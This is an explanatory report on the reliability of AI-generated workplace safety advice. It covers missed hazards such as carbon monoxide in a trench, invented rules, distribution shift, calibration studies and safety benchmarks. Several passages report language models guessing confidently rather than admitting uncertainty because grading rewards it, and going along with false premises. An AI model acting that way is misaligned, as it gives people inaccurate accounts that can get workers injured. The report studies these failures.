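# Checking AI safety advice in changing and unpredictable workplaces

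## What AI safety advice is and how it fails

AI safety advice is any hazard list, risk assessment, procedure, warning or recommendation that an AI system produces and that people at work may act on. Much of it comes from language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which write text in response to requests. People use it mainly to save time. According to slides from Michigan Tech, drafting and formatting a safety policy takes 12 to 15 days by hand and one day with AI. Someone still has to check the draft, which is hard because it can be fluent, tidy and accurate line by line and still leave out a hazard that injures someone.

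*LM-DSB* (2026) describes a system that writes daily safety bulletins for construction sites, using weather data, regulations and a library of safety documents. In an expert evaluation (N = 40), people from the industry found its output acceptable for practical use. But in one test case, a trench with confined spaces and diesel heating in cold weather, the system missed the danger of carbon monoxide. Diesel heaters give off this colourless, odourless gas, which can build up in a trench and kill the people working there. The system had relevant documents on each factor but failed to connect them.

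The model used for the bulletins was small by 2026 standards, with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a larger one might well have made the connection. But a supervisor cannot tell from the bulletin's wording whether the connection is missing.

### Risk assessments and controls

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as an unsupported trench wall. Risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and the University of Strathclyde's *OHS Hazard Identification and Risk Management Standard v1.1* defines it as the product of the two. Many firms score each from 1 to 5. A trench collapse that is unlikely (2) but fatal (5) then scores 10, and a twisted ankle that is likely (4) but minor (2) scores 8. A risk assessment records the hazards in a task, how likely and how severe the harm from each is, and what the employer will do about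 them. A hazard that nobody thought of gets no score, so the finished form looks the same as it would if that risk didn't exist.

A job hazard analysis is a risk assessment that involves identifying what could hurt someone at each step of a task. For laying a pipe in a trench, the steps would be digging, fitting the supports, climbing down, laying the pipe and backfilling. Workers also do a much shorter version just before they start, based on the conditions in front of them. People in construction call this a point-of-work risk assessment.

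None of these records was consistently good before AI arrived. *Application of large language models as decision support tools* cites multiple studies that found large differences between sectors and organisations in how complete and rigorous risk assessments are. Busy supervisors also sometimes reuse last year's form with a new date, so an AI draft should be compared with what a supervisor would actually have written.

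A control is a measure that removes or reduces a hazard. Safety professionals rank controls by how well they work. Whoever plans the job is supposed to start with the most effective kind and move down the ranking only when the better kinds are impracticable or leave some risk.

| Kind of control | How it works | Against carbon monoxide from a diesel heater in a trench |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Takes the hazard away, or takes people away from it | Assemble the pipe above ground, so that nobody enters the trench |
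| Substitution | Swaps the hazard for a lesser one | Use an electric heater |
| Engineering control | Puts a physical device between the hazard and people | Ventilate the trench with a fan and duct the exhaust away |
| Administrative control | Changes how people work | Test the air before entry and require a permit |
| Personal protective equipment | Protects the person who wears it | Wear breathing apparatus with its own air supply |

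WorkSafe Victoria's *Safe Work Method Statements (SWMS)* works through a painting job in which people could fall more than two metres. The contractor first identifies the parts that painters can do from the ground with scrapers and roller poles, then replaces ladders with scaffolding for the rest. Finally, the contractor uses training, warning signs and supervision to address the risk that somebody misuses the scaffold.

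The order matters because the controls near the bottom depend on people doing the right thing every shift. Removing a hazard avoids that dependence. A draft that answers each hazard with training, signs and a hard hat may be a poor assessment even though every box is filled in.

### Documents, alerts and predictions

AI safety advice reaches a workplace in three forms. Language models draft documents. Camera and sensor systems flag hazards as they appear, such as a worker without a helmet or a driver who seems drowsy. Predictive systems learn from incident records and rank tasks or sites by how likely an accident is. *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Occupational Environment, Health and Safety*, Evemy's literature review for the US National Safety Council, separates generative AI, which produces new text or images, from the systems that only classify or predict.

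Separating the three is useful because they fail in different ways. A camera system's most dangerous failure is not raising an alert when it should. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) gives the example of a system that raises no alert about an unusual site condition, such as a crane in use at a warehouse, and warns that the employer cannot then use the missing alert as an excuse. Safe Work Australia (2026) similarly says that an employer who relies too heavily on technology to detect fatigue may miss or underestimate it. Too many alerts are also harmful because people stop paying attention to them.

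The danger with a predictive system is a risk score that is too low. Morgan Lewis describes a model that rates a task as low risk because crews have always finished it without incident, even though the weather, the conditions or the crew's experience has since changed. The score may summarize the past fairly, but it is a poor guide to work under different circumstances.

Documents are harder to check than alerts or scores, and most of what follows concerns them. A twelve-page method statement (a written plan of how a crew will do a job safely) makes hundreds of claims, most of them correct, while an alert or a score makes only one. People also file the document, copy it and train new workers from it.

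### Omissions and false statements

A false statement is incorrect information in the advice, such as an invented rule or a limit from another country. An omission is a hazard or control that the advice should include but does not.

One way AI safety advice fails is by stating something false. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* describes a safety professional, Brandon, who asked an AI system about rupture disks, thin plates that protect chemical reactors from overpressure by bursting at a set pressure. The system gave him data for pressure relief valves, which open and then close again. Brandon had decades of experience and saw the mistake at once, but he worried that a less experienced colleague might overlook it. Even that colleague could have caught it by checking the answer against the question or a manufacturer's data sheet, because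 the wrong device appeared in the answer.

AI safety advice can also fail by leaving out important details. *SAFARI* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for AI-assisted hazard analysis of cars. In one problem, a car travels at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind another vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. In the experts' reference answer, the car produces unwanted drive force on a downhill road and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. In the AI's answer, the car accelerates unexpectedly on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. The AI's answer reads well and has the right malfunction, collision and road users, but it omits the slope and the distance. Both can affect how well the driver could regain control, and therefore how serious the risk is. The short scenario that accompanies the example mentions the distance but not the slope, so the experts seem to have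 added the slope themselves.

A reader who sees only the AI's answer has no sign that something is missing. Finding the gap requires comparing the answer with a second list, made from knowledge of the road or the site. Proofreading is a weak check on AI safety advice mainly because it tests only the sentences that are there.

Counting the hazards on a list does not show whether it is complete either. Lawani, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment vs Artificial Intelligence*, compared risk assessments by 25 postgraduate construction students with one from ChatGPT for the same task. The students identified 21 types of hazard and ChatGPT identified 20, but ChatGPT missed 10 of the students' hazards and the students missed 9 of ChatGPT's. Only 11 of the 30 types appeared on both lists, so each list lacked about a third of the combined total, and there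 may have been hazards that neither contained. The comparison shows that a list of 20 hazards can look complete and still lack 10, but it was a pilot with students on one task, so the percentages should not be applied to working crews.

WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, has seen both kinds of error in AI-generated safety documents. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) summarises the regulator's advisory on these problems. Some documents cited the laws of other provinces or US standards. Others left out hazards specific to the workplace or procedures that the employer was required to have. The advisory gives no counts, so it shows that these errors reach real workplaces but not how often.

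In one case, a drug manufacturer relied on AI advice that left out a legal requirement. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration to the firm, which had used AI to write its specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that the firm had never done process validation, the legally required work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because, in the letter's words, its AI agent "never told you it was required". The owner could have looked up any rule the AI cited, but she had no reason to look up process validation when the AI never mentioned it.

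Some errors fall between the two kinds. In the University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025), staff of a chemical engineering department asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of an experiment with hydrochloric acid, with no other context. It wrote a plausible one for a school science laboratory. The test was a little unfair, since one more sentence would have specified the setting. But people in a hurry do write requests like that, and the model guessed instead of asking. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) found a similar problem in small construction safety tools written by language models. Every request included the same instruction to fill in missing values. The finished tools ran on invented values more often when the information in the request was incomplete, as it typically is in talk on a building site. These values were false statements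 that began as omissions by the person asking.

### What makes work variable

On a fixed production line, the machine and its guard stay in place and mostly the same people run the line each day, so a good risk assessment stays accurate for months. If an AI draft of the assessment contains a mistake, the firm has time to find it and needs to correct it only once.

Conditions on a construction site, by contrast, keep changing. Overnight rain can soak the ground beside a trench and make its wall collapse the next day. Crews change, and the new workers have not heard about the buried cable. Workers put up, move and take down scaffolds, trench supports and temporary power lines while others work around them. Several employers share the site, so one contractor may dig the trench and another bring the heater, each with a sound risk assessment for its own job but neither assessment covering carbon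 monoxide. In an emergency, people go to places that no plan covered, often fast and without their usual equipment.

The same workplace can be both predictable and unpredictable. A factory is predictable until a machine jams and someone reaches into it. Morgan Lewis' crane was at a warehouse, which seems like one of the more predictable places to work. So whether advice needs a closer look depends more on the task and the day than on the industry.

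AI safety advice is more likely to leave out something important when working conditions change often, because the relevant fact may be only a few hours old and known only to people on site. These changes also increase distribution shift, the difference between the situations an AI system was trained or tested on and those in which people use it.

### How far the tools are used

The fullest catalogue of AI uses is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It lists 247 uses across 14 sectors, 150 from an anonymous survey between August and November 2024 and the rest from HSE staff. Drafting and checking safety documents was the largest identified use, at 25.1%, which put written documents well ahead of the other two forms of advice. Computer vision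 made up 10.1%, driver monitoring 9.3% and the analysis of past incidents 3.2%.

These are shares of reported uses, so they do not measure what fraction of British workplaces use AI. Respondents were volunteers recruited largely through LinkedIn, and the tools they described were those available in 2024. In one database entry, a firm reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, generated its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. The entry does not explain how accuracy was measured, and a count of correct statements would miss every omission. The firm did have managers review the documents, and it did not use the tool for high-risk operations.

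American figures are newer and higher. *The Safety Shift* (2026), from Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, reports a survey of 1,053 US leaders in environment, health and safety (EHS) from February and March 2026. In their safety programmes, 20% reported extensive use of AI, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and only 2% no use. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, and the respondents were managers describing their own organisations, so the figures may somewhat overstate adoption. Their most common concern, named by 51%, was overreliance on AI in place of human judgment.

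EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026) reports a lower figure, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) in October 2026. It found that 86% of companies were exploring or implementing AI for safety, and that 66% of those had begun within the past two years. "Exploring" includes firms that are only researching the technology, so the share using AI daily must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. An ASSP white paper described most of the society's interested members as still in the exploratory phase. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the gap between their figures is not evidence of a trend. Harm is harder to count than use, but EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) covers a survey in which 20% of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI safety document.

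Two lesser findings from Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council are relevant to variable work. Only 30% of respondents had digitised their permit-to-work systems, which control who may start a dangerous job and under what conditions, while 58% had digitised the data sheets that come with chemicals. An AI system that draws on a company's digital records will often have better information about the chemicals than about that day's jobs. Of the respondents, 44% planned to rely on automation or AI to help make up for retiring safety staff, some of whom will have the kind of experience it took to catch the mistake about rupture disks.

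## Why AI is less reliable in changing and unusual work

How often an AI system is wrong depends on the jobs people give it as well as on the system. To find the overall error, multiply each situation's share of the work by the error rate in that situation, then add up the results:

overall error = sum over situations of (share of work × error rate)

Suppose an AI system gets 2% of routine jobs wrong and 30% of unusual ones. In a plant where 5% of jobs are unusual, its overall error rate is (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 3.4%. On a construction site where 40% are unusual, it is (0.60 × 2%) + (0.40 × 30%) = 13.2%. A vendor who tested the system in the plant could truthfully advertise 96.6% accuracy, but the same system would be only 86.8% accurate on the construction site.

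This is the simplest form of distribution shift, in which only the mix of work changes. A site may also have jobs that the test never contained, and nobody knows what error rate to use for them. The sum counts every mistake equally, so it makes the system look safer than it is if the unusual jobs, such as clearing a jammed machine, are the dangerous ones.

### Training rewards average performance

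Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its average error over a very large number of examples. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the brittleness of language models to this focus on average error, because it gives developers little reason to improve performance on rare cases.

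The invented system shows why. With the plant's mix of jobs, halving the error on routine work lowers the total error from 3.4% to 2.45%, while halving the error on unusual work lowers it only to 2.65%. A developer trying to reduce the average error would therefore start with routine jobs. With the construction site's mix, halving the error on routine work gives a total of 12.6%, while halving it on unusual work gives 7.2%, so the site would benefit much more from the improvement on unusual work.

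Barker and colleagues tested three models on arithmetic word problems after changing only the numbers and recalculating the answers. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school problems that take several steps. On two sets of shorter and more regular problems, most results stayed near or above 98%. A crane lift plan is more like the GSM8K problems, since it repeats the same calculation with a new load, reach and ground.

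The results may overstate the drop. The altered problems were based on ones a model had already solved, and a model may fail a problem on a second try even with the same numbers. The models also had to do the arithmetic without running code, a limit that a firm can easily avoid.

### Rare situations leave few traces in training data

Each time a fact appears in the training text, it shifts the model's parameters slightly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that the expected shift is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later shifts from common material can overwrite those from rare material. When a fact has left only a weak trace in the parameters, the model tends to produce something common that fits the sentence. For most trenches, the common hazards are the right ones to list. A trench with a diesel heater is less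 common, even though trenches, heaters and cold weather are all ordinary. This may be part of why the bulletin system missed the carbon monoxide.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical lower limit on a model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After the first stage of training, the model's rate of false answers about such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

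The proof relies on an older statistical result, which the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) restates. The share of observations that occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more unfamiliar ones. A model can learn from thousands of examples that a trench in wet clay needs support, but it can't work out the depth of the gas main under a particular street from other streets, just as it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

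Much of what experienced crews know is missing from the training data. Badhe and colleagues say that text covers some kinds of knowledge thinly, including procedural and tacit knowledge. For example, a fitter may know that a particular valve sticks after a cold night, but probably nobody has written it down.

A model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have discouraged this by grading models with a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so models score better on average by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that wrong guesses are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

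Recent models abstain far more often than earlier ones. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the lowest figure is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. The questions have changed since the earlier version, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. A low figure does not mean that a model knows a lot, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

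Abstaining mostly prevents false statements. It does much less about omissions, because nobody asks the model about the hazard that its draft leaves out.

### Missing site information

A supervisor who walks to a trench will notice the wet ground, the new crew and the lorry parked too close to the edge without setting out to look for them. An AI system has only its training, the request and any documents or sensors people have connected to it. If nobody mentions the lorry and it doesn't appear in those documents or sensor readings, the AI's safety advice won't account for it.

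Models are fairly good at noticing missing information when they can't answer without it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and phi4-mini) on 4,473 altered versions of 100 school maths problems. Most of the changes left the answer the same, but 389 versions had no valid answer, and the model was supposed to refuse or point out the problem. Results on these depended heavily on what was wrong with the question.

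| What was wrong | Share that the models flagged | A similar request at work |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information was missing | 92–95% | Choose a trench support without the depth or soil type |
| The evidence was made up | 78–90% | Rely on a test certificate that does not exist |
| Nobody could know the value yet | 36–74% | State next month's groundwater level |
| Something in the question did not exist | 33–67% | Give the exposure limit for an invented product |
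| The premise was impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini | Plan access to a four-metre trench with a two-metre ladder |

The figures for missing information are high, and these models were not strong even when Golsefid tested them. But a missing number is hard to overlook because the sum can't be answered without it, whereas a risk assessment can have text in every box even when the soil type is missing. The Cambridge chemists found a similar problem when ChatGPT assumed that their experiment was in a school.

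Asking directly about site conditions also helps. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included questions that no model could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. The better models typically put their confidence at 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. A supervisor who asks "How wet is the ground beside my trench?" would probably get an honest answer, but may not realise that the ground matters and may ask only for a risk assessment.

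### Requests that rest on a false premise

The lowest scores in Golsefid's tests came on questions with impossible premises. Three of the four models did the arithmetic and returned a number more than nine times out of ten. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, but they did not stop the models from flagging missing information. GPT-4o mini graded all the responses, including its own, so the exact percentages are less certain than the gap between them.

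People drafting safety documents usually mention a premise while asking for something else, and rarely ask whether it is true. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested how this affects whether models correct false claims, using 300 claims and eight models. They first presented each claim alone, then put it inside a routine task with background, a required output and an instruction that discouraged extra commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%. Qwen3.5-Plus held up best, going from 98.7% to 79.7%.

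Correction rates in ordinary use are probably a little higher than the lowest figures. Telling a model to leave out commentary makes a correction less likely, and the researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, so the rates may reflect the worst of several attempts. Still, a busy supervisor might well type "just give me the form, no explanations."

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the reason. Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that it rated the false words about equally improbable with and without the surrounding task. The task changed the model's response, but the model still detected the error.

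Suppose a supervisor asks for a briefing on entering a tank that is low in oxygen and adds that the crew will wear dust masks. Any current model could explain, if asked, that dust masks filter particles and supply no oxygen. The danger is that it explains how to fit the masks without mentioning this. Now suppose the supervisor writes that the power to a cable is off, but someone has turned it back on. Even a model that corrected every false claim in the experiment could miss this error, because those claims contradicted general knowledge, whereas only a test at the cable could show that the power is on.

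A model's confidence also gives little warning that a question rests on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 sound questions from Reddit users with 500 that contained a false assumption. Scores for how well five models' confidence in their answers separated the two groups ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

### Different wording and repeated runs

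An AI model may give different advice when two supervisors describe the same job differently, or when one supervisor sends the same request twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research-type tasks that involved web browsing and files, and 26 simulated customer service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times and also received five rewordings of the instructions.

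The researchers scored outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four of the five succeed. Outcome consistency was low in every model, including the newest, and sensitivity to rewording varied a lot between models. The models handled technical faults and changed data formats much better.

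Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, where the model's accuracy was 62.8%, and 0.84 on the other, where it was 79.5%. These scores also cover the steps the model took and the resources it used, so they are not the chance of getting the same answer twice.

Stronger models handled rewording well in Golsefid's tests. o4-mini scored 0.97 on paraphrased problems and 0.98 on the originals, and spelling mistakes and odd formatting made almost no difference to it. Long tasks probably produce less consistent results because they have many points at which two runs can diverge, while a school problem has one short chain of reasoning. A twelve-page method statement is more like a long task. One run may include the overhead power line and the next may leave it out, and a supervisor who runs the request once will see only one version.

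Other text in the request can also change the answer. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, placed 100 statements about invented things before true statements and asked 21 open models whether the true ones were correct. The models often rejected or stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the added text. Familiar fiction generally had a smaller effect than newly invented material. A request full of a site's own abbreviations and product names is a much milder case, and nobody seems to have measured its effect.

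### Stated confidence

A model's confidence may not fall when the work becomes unfamiliar, so it is not always a useful warning. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, but it can be well calibrated on one kind of work and badly calibrated on another.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine problems, or 10.3%.

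The model's confidence was still useful for ranking problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Choosing only problems with high ratings tends to select ones the model has overrated, so its confidence may be less inflated across all unsolved problems.

On more ordinary questions, the best models do well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between stated confidence and result, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating confidence to match. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also found Claude Opus 4.6 almost perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and average confidence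 both at 83.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched Claude in the first study, gave high confidence in these tests almost regardless of the question.

In other studies, confidence also varied by model and task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 to 100 out of 100 for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that overconfidence depended on the task, and that the worst cases combined low accuracy with high stated confidence. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on the user's own device stayed near 100% confidence almost regardless of its accuracy. It also made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise.

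Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the tests. When Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 customer service tasks with known errors, the models' measured calibration improved noticeably, because a model that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. They also found that newer models were better calibrated, but the ability to tell successes from failures had improved less evenly, and barely at all on the research-type tasks.

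A 95% confidence rating may not be equally trustworthy for an assessment of ladder work and an assessment of a lift beside a fresh excavation. It is also unclear whether a 95% rating for a whole document would account for what the draft leaves out.

### Conditions that change after the advice

Safety advice that was correct when written can become wrong when the workplace changes. For example, a lifting plan no longer fits the site once another contractor has put up a scaffold within the crane's reach. Plans written by people also go out of date, but a supervisor who wrote the plan and works on the site may notice that an assumption has failed, whereas an AI system that receives no further information after producing the plan cannot.

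Models also often give outdated information about things that changed after their training data ended, as Badhe and colleagues describe. This could include a workplace exposure limit. Searching current regulations reduces that problem but doesn't help with the scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time, since performance can decline unnoticed as conditions change from those of the original test.

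### People also do worse on unfamiliar work

Unfamiliar situations make people less reliable too. In the comparison with ChatGPT, the construction students missed nine types of hazard that it had listed, and a supervisor who has never seen a diesel heater in a trench may not think of carbon monoxide either. So a higher AI error rate on unusual jobs is not enough reason to prefer a person. The choice should depend on how well each would do on the same unusual job, with the information each would really have.

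That last condition favours people on site, who can look, ask the crew, test the air or stop the job. A consultant who writes the assessment from an office in another city and has never visited the site lacks much the same information as the AI, but may be quicker to phone and ask.

If a hundred sites use the same model, they could all receive advice with the same omission, whereas a hundred supervisors will make many different mistakes. A person normally reads the AI's draft, so the result depends on the reader as well as the AI. Readers tend to check a machine's output less than they should, which is known as automation bias.

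### AI is improving quickly on novel tasks

The other objection is that these weaknesses are disappearing. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system in small, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

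The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5% for the best system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Older tests may also have made models look worse than they were. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% within four attempts. But a workplace usually gets one attempt, and it has no answer key for picking the best of four drafts.

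This progress is relevant to safety work. In ARC-AGI-3, as on a first day at an unfamiliar site, nobody explains the rules, and the freelance projects are varied, paid work that a client has to be able to use. A system that handles both should be better at recognizing how a heater, a trench and cold weather are connected. Many of the weak results on altered questions and false premises also come from models at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

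Unlike an AI giving safety advice at work, a system in ARC-AGI-3 can try something, see what happens and try again without hurting anyone. A risk assessment for a trench gets no such feedback until people are inside it. Freelance clients supply a brief and files and can inspect the finished work for faults, but an omission from a hazard list is hard to see. Tests built around safety tasks, such as SafeBuild-Bench, are closer to workplace safety work.

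If improvements cut the invented system's error rate on unusual jobs from 30% to 10%, its overall error rate would fall from 3.4% to 2.4% at the plant and from 13.2% to 5.2% at the construction site. The site would gain far more but would still have over twice the plant's error rate. Any further reduction would depend partly on the model and partly on whether people gave it details of current conditions, such as the lorry at the edge of the trench.

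## How AI has performed on safety tasks

Tests of AI on safety tasks range from multiple-choice exam questions, where the right answer is always among the options, to photographs of worksites, where the AI has to notice the hazard itself. Systems have generally scored lower on tests closer to real work. The tests measure different things, though, so scores of 85 on one and 60 on another do not mean the second task is 25 points harder.

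### Everyday advice and exam questions

*The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* (2023), by Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues, reports one of the first tests. Experts examined ChatGPT's everyday safety advice on nine topics, including supervising children near water and operating heavy machinery while tired. They found incorrect and potentially harmful statements, and noticed that the answers put much of the responsibility on the individual. Nine cases are too few to show how common these problems are, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old.

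*Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (Sammour, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 385 multiple-choice questions from two question banks for US safety certificates. GPT-4o averaged 84.6% and GPT-3.5 73.8%, against a pass mark of about 60%. Both models did well on management systems, hazard control and occupational health. They did worst on science and mathematics, and on emergency response and fire prevention.

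The researchers then looked at 42 answers to the hardest questions. They attributed 38% of the errors to missing knowledge, 31% to faulty reasoning, 24% to losing track of details and 7% to arithmetic. One question was about how far a worker would fall before a safety line went tight, with the line anchored above the point where it joined the harness. The model answered as if the two points were at the same height, which is more common. That mistake overstates the fall, so it errs on the safe side, but the same assumption would understate the fall if the anchor were below the harness.

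The form of the instructions also affected the scores. GPT-4o scored highest (88.8%) and lowest (81.0%) with instructions that differed only in whether the model gave its reasoning before or after its answer. The instructions that produced GPT-4o's second-best score produced GPT-3.5's worst, so a firm that has tuned its instructions to one model should retest them when it switches to another.

A multiple-choice question states the problem and includes the correct answer among the options. A model that picks the right fire extinguisher out of four may still write a welding procedure that doesn't mention extinguishers.

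### Written hazard analyses

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, leaves much more for the model to work out. Engineers use it to find ways a chemical plant could go wrong. A team goes through a diagram of the pipes and instruments section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team might list a failed pump as the cause, an overheated reactor as the consequence and an automatic shutdown as a safeguard.

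In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) produce HAZOP worksheets for the same diagram without human help. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which only about 13 would have been valid at the highest rate. The safeguards also relied heavily on procedures, which are near the bottom of the ranking of controls.

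Similarity scores can be high even when the content is poor, because two worksheets about the same plant share many words whether or not their scenarios make sense. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (Adil, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used similarity scores to evaluate descriptions of 1,100 site photographs, and GPT-4o scored 0.906 out of 1. However, GPT-4-turbo had drafted the reference descriptions and one expert had corrected them, so the score may partly reflect how similarly two OpenAI models write. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4-turbo concludes "No hazards are present" after describing an unsecured ladder and the risk that the worker could fall.

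Most of those models date from 2024. *SAFARI* tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses for cars. The models nearly always identified who could be hurt, usually scoring above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at reproducing the experts' account of how the harm would happen, with a best score of 0.2.

The models also had to rate each hazard. Car engineers grade how often a situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could prevent it, then use a table to convert the three grades into a safety class. At best, the models got 53% of the classes right. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity grade whenever the scenario includes a pedestrian or cyclist. Following these rules produced more accurate severity grades than 12 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

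Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of hazards they wrongly classed as needing no special safety requirements from 14.9% to 41.0%. Reasoning first had helped GPT-4o on the safety exam, so instructions that work for exam questions may not work for a risk assessment. This test was about cars rather than building sites, but a workplace risk assessment also involves grading likelihood and severity.

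Lawani and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with 25 construction students was closer to ordinary site paperwork. It covered controls as well as hazards. ChatGPT listed 15 controls that the students missed, and the students listed 16 that ChatGPT missed. The students' list seems to combine the work of all 25, so a single student might well have done worse than ChatGPT. In *Exploring AI in Construction Health and Safety*, Hare describes giving his students and ChatGPT the same criteria. ChatGPT found many standard hazards but missed some key risks.

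### Experts working with AI

In practice, a person usually corrects the AI's draft. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, tested this with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 Turbo, on four machines: a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. ChatGPT identified each machine's hazards and chose how reliable the machine's safety functions had to be, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Experts reviewed the output and prompted ChatGPT again where they disagreed. By the end, all four analyses fully matched the published answers. For the gate, the work took about 30 minutes instead of an hour.

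The full match is less impressive because the experts kept revising the prompts until the output agreed with the published answer. Their prompts also gave away parts of that answer. For the weaving machine, they told ChatGPT to focus on crushing injuries between two named parts when the machine restarts unexpectedly, which is the main hazard in the published answer. ChatGPT mentioned safe torque off, a function that prevents a motor from restarting, only after the experts named it in a follow-up prompt. The title's reference to Clever Hans fits, because the horse seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language.

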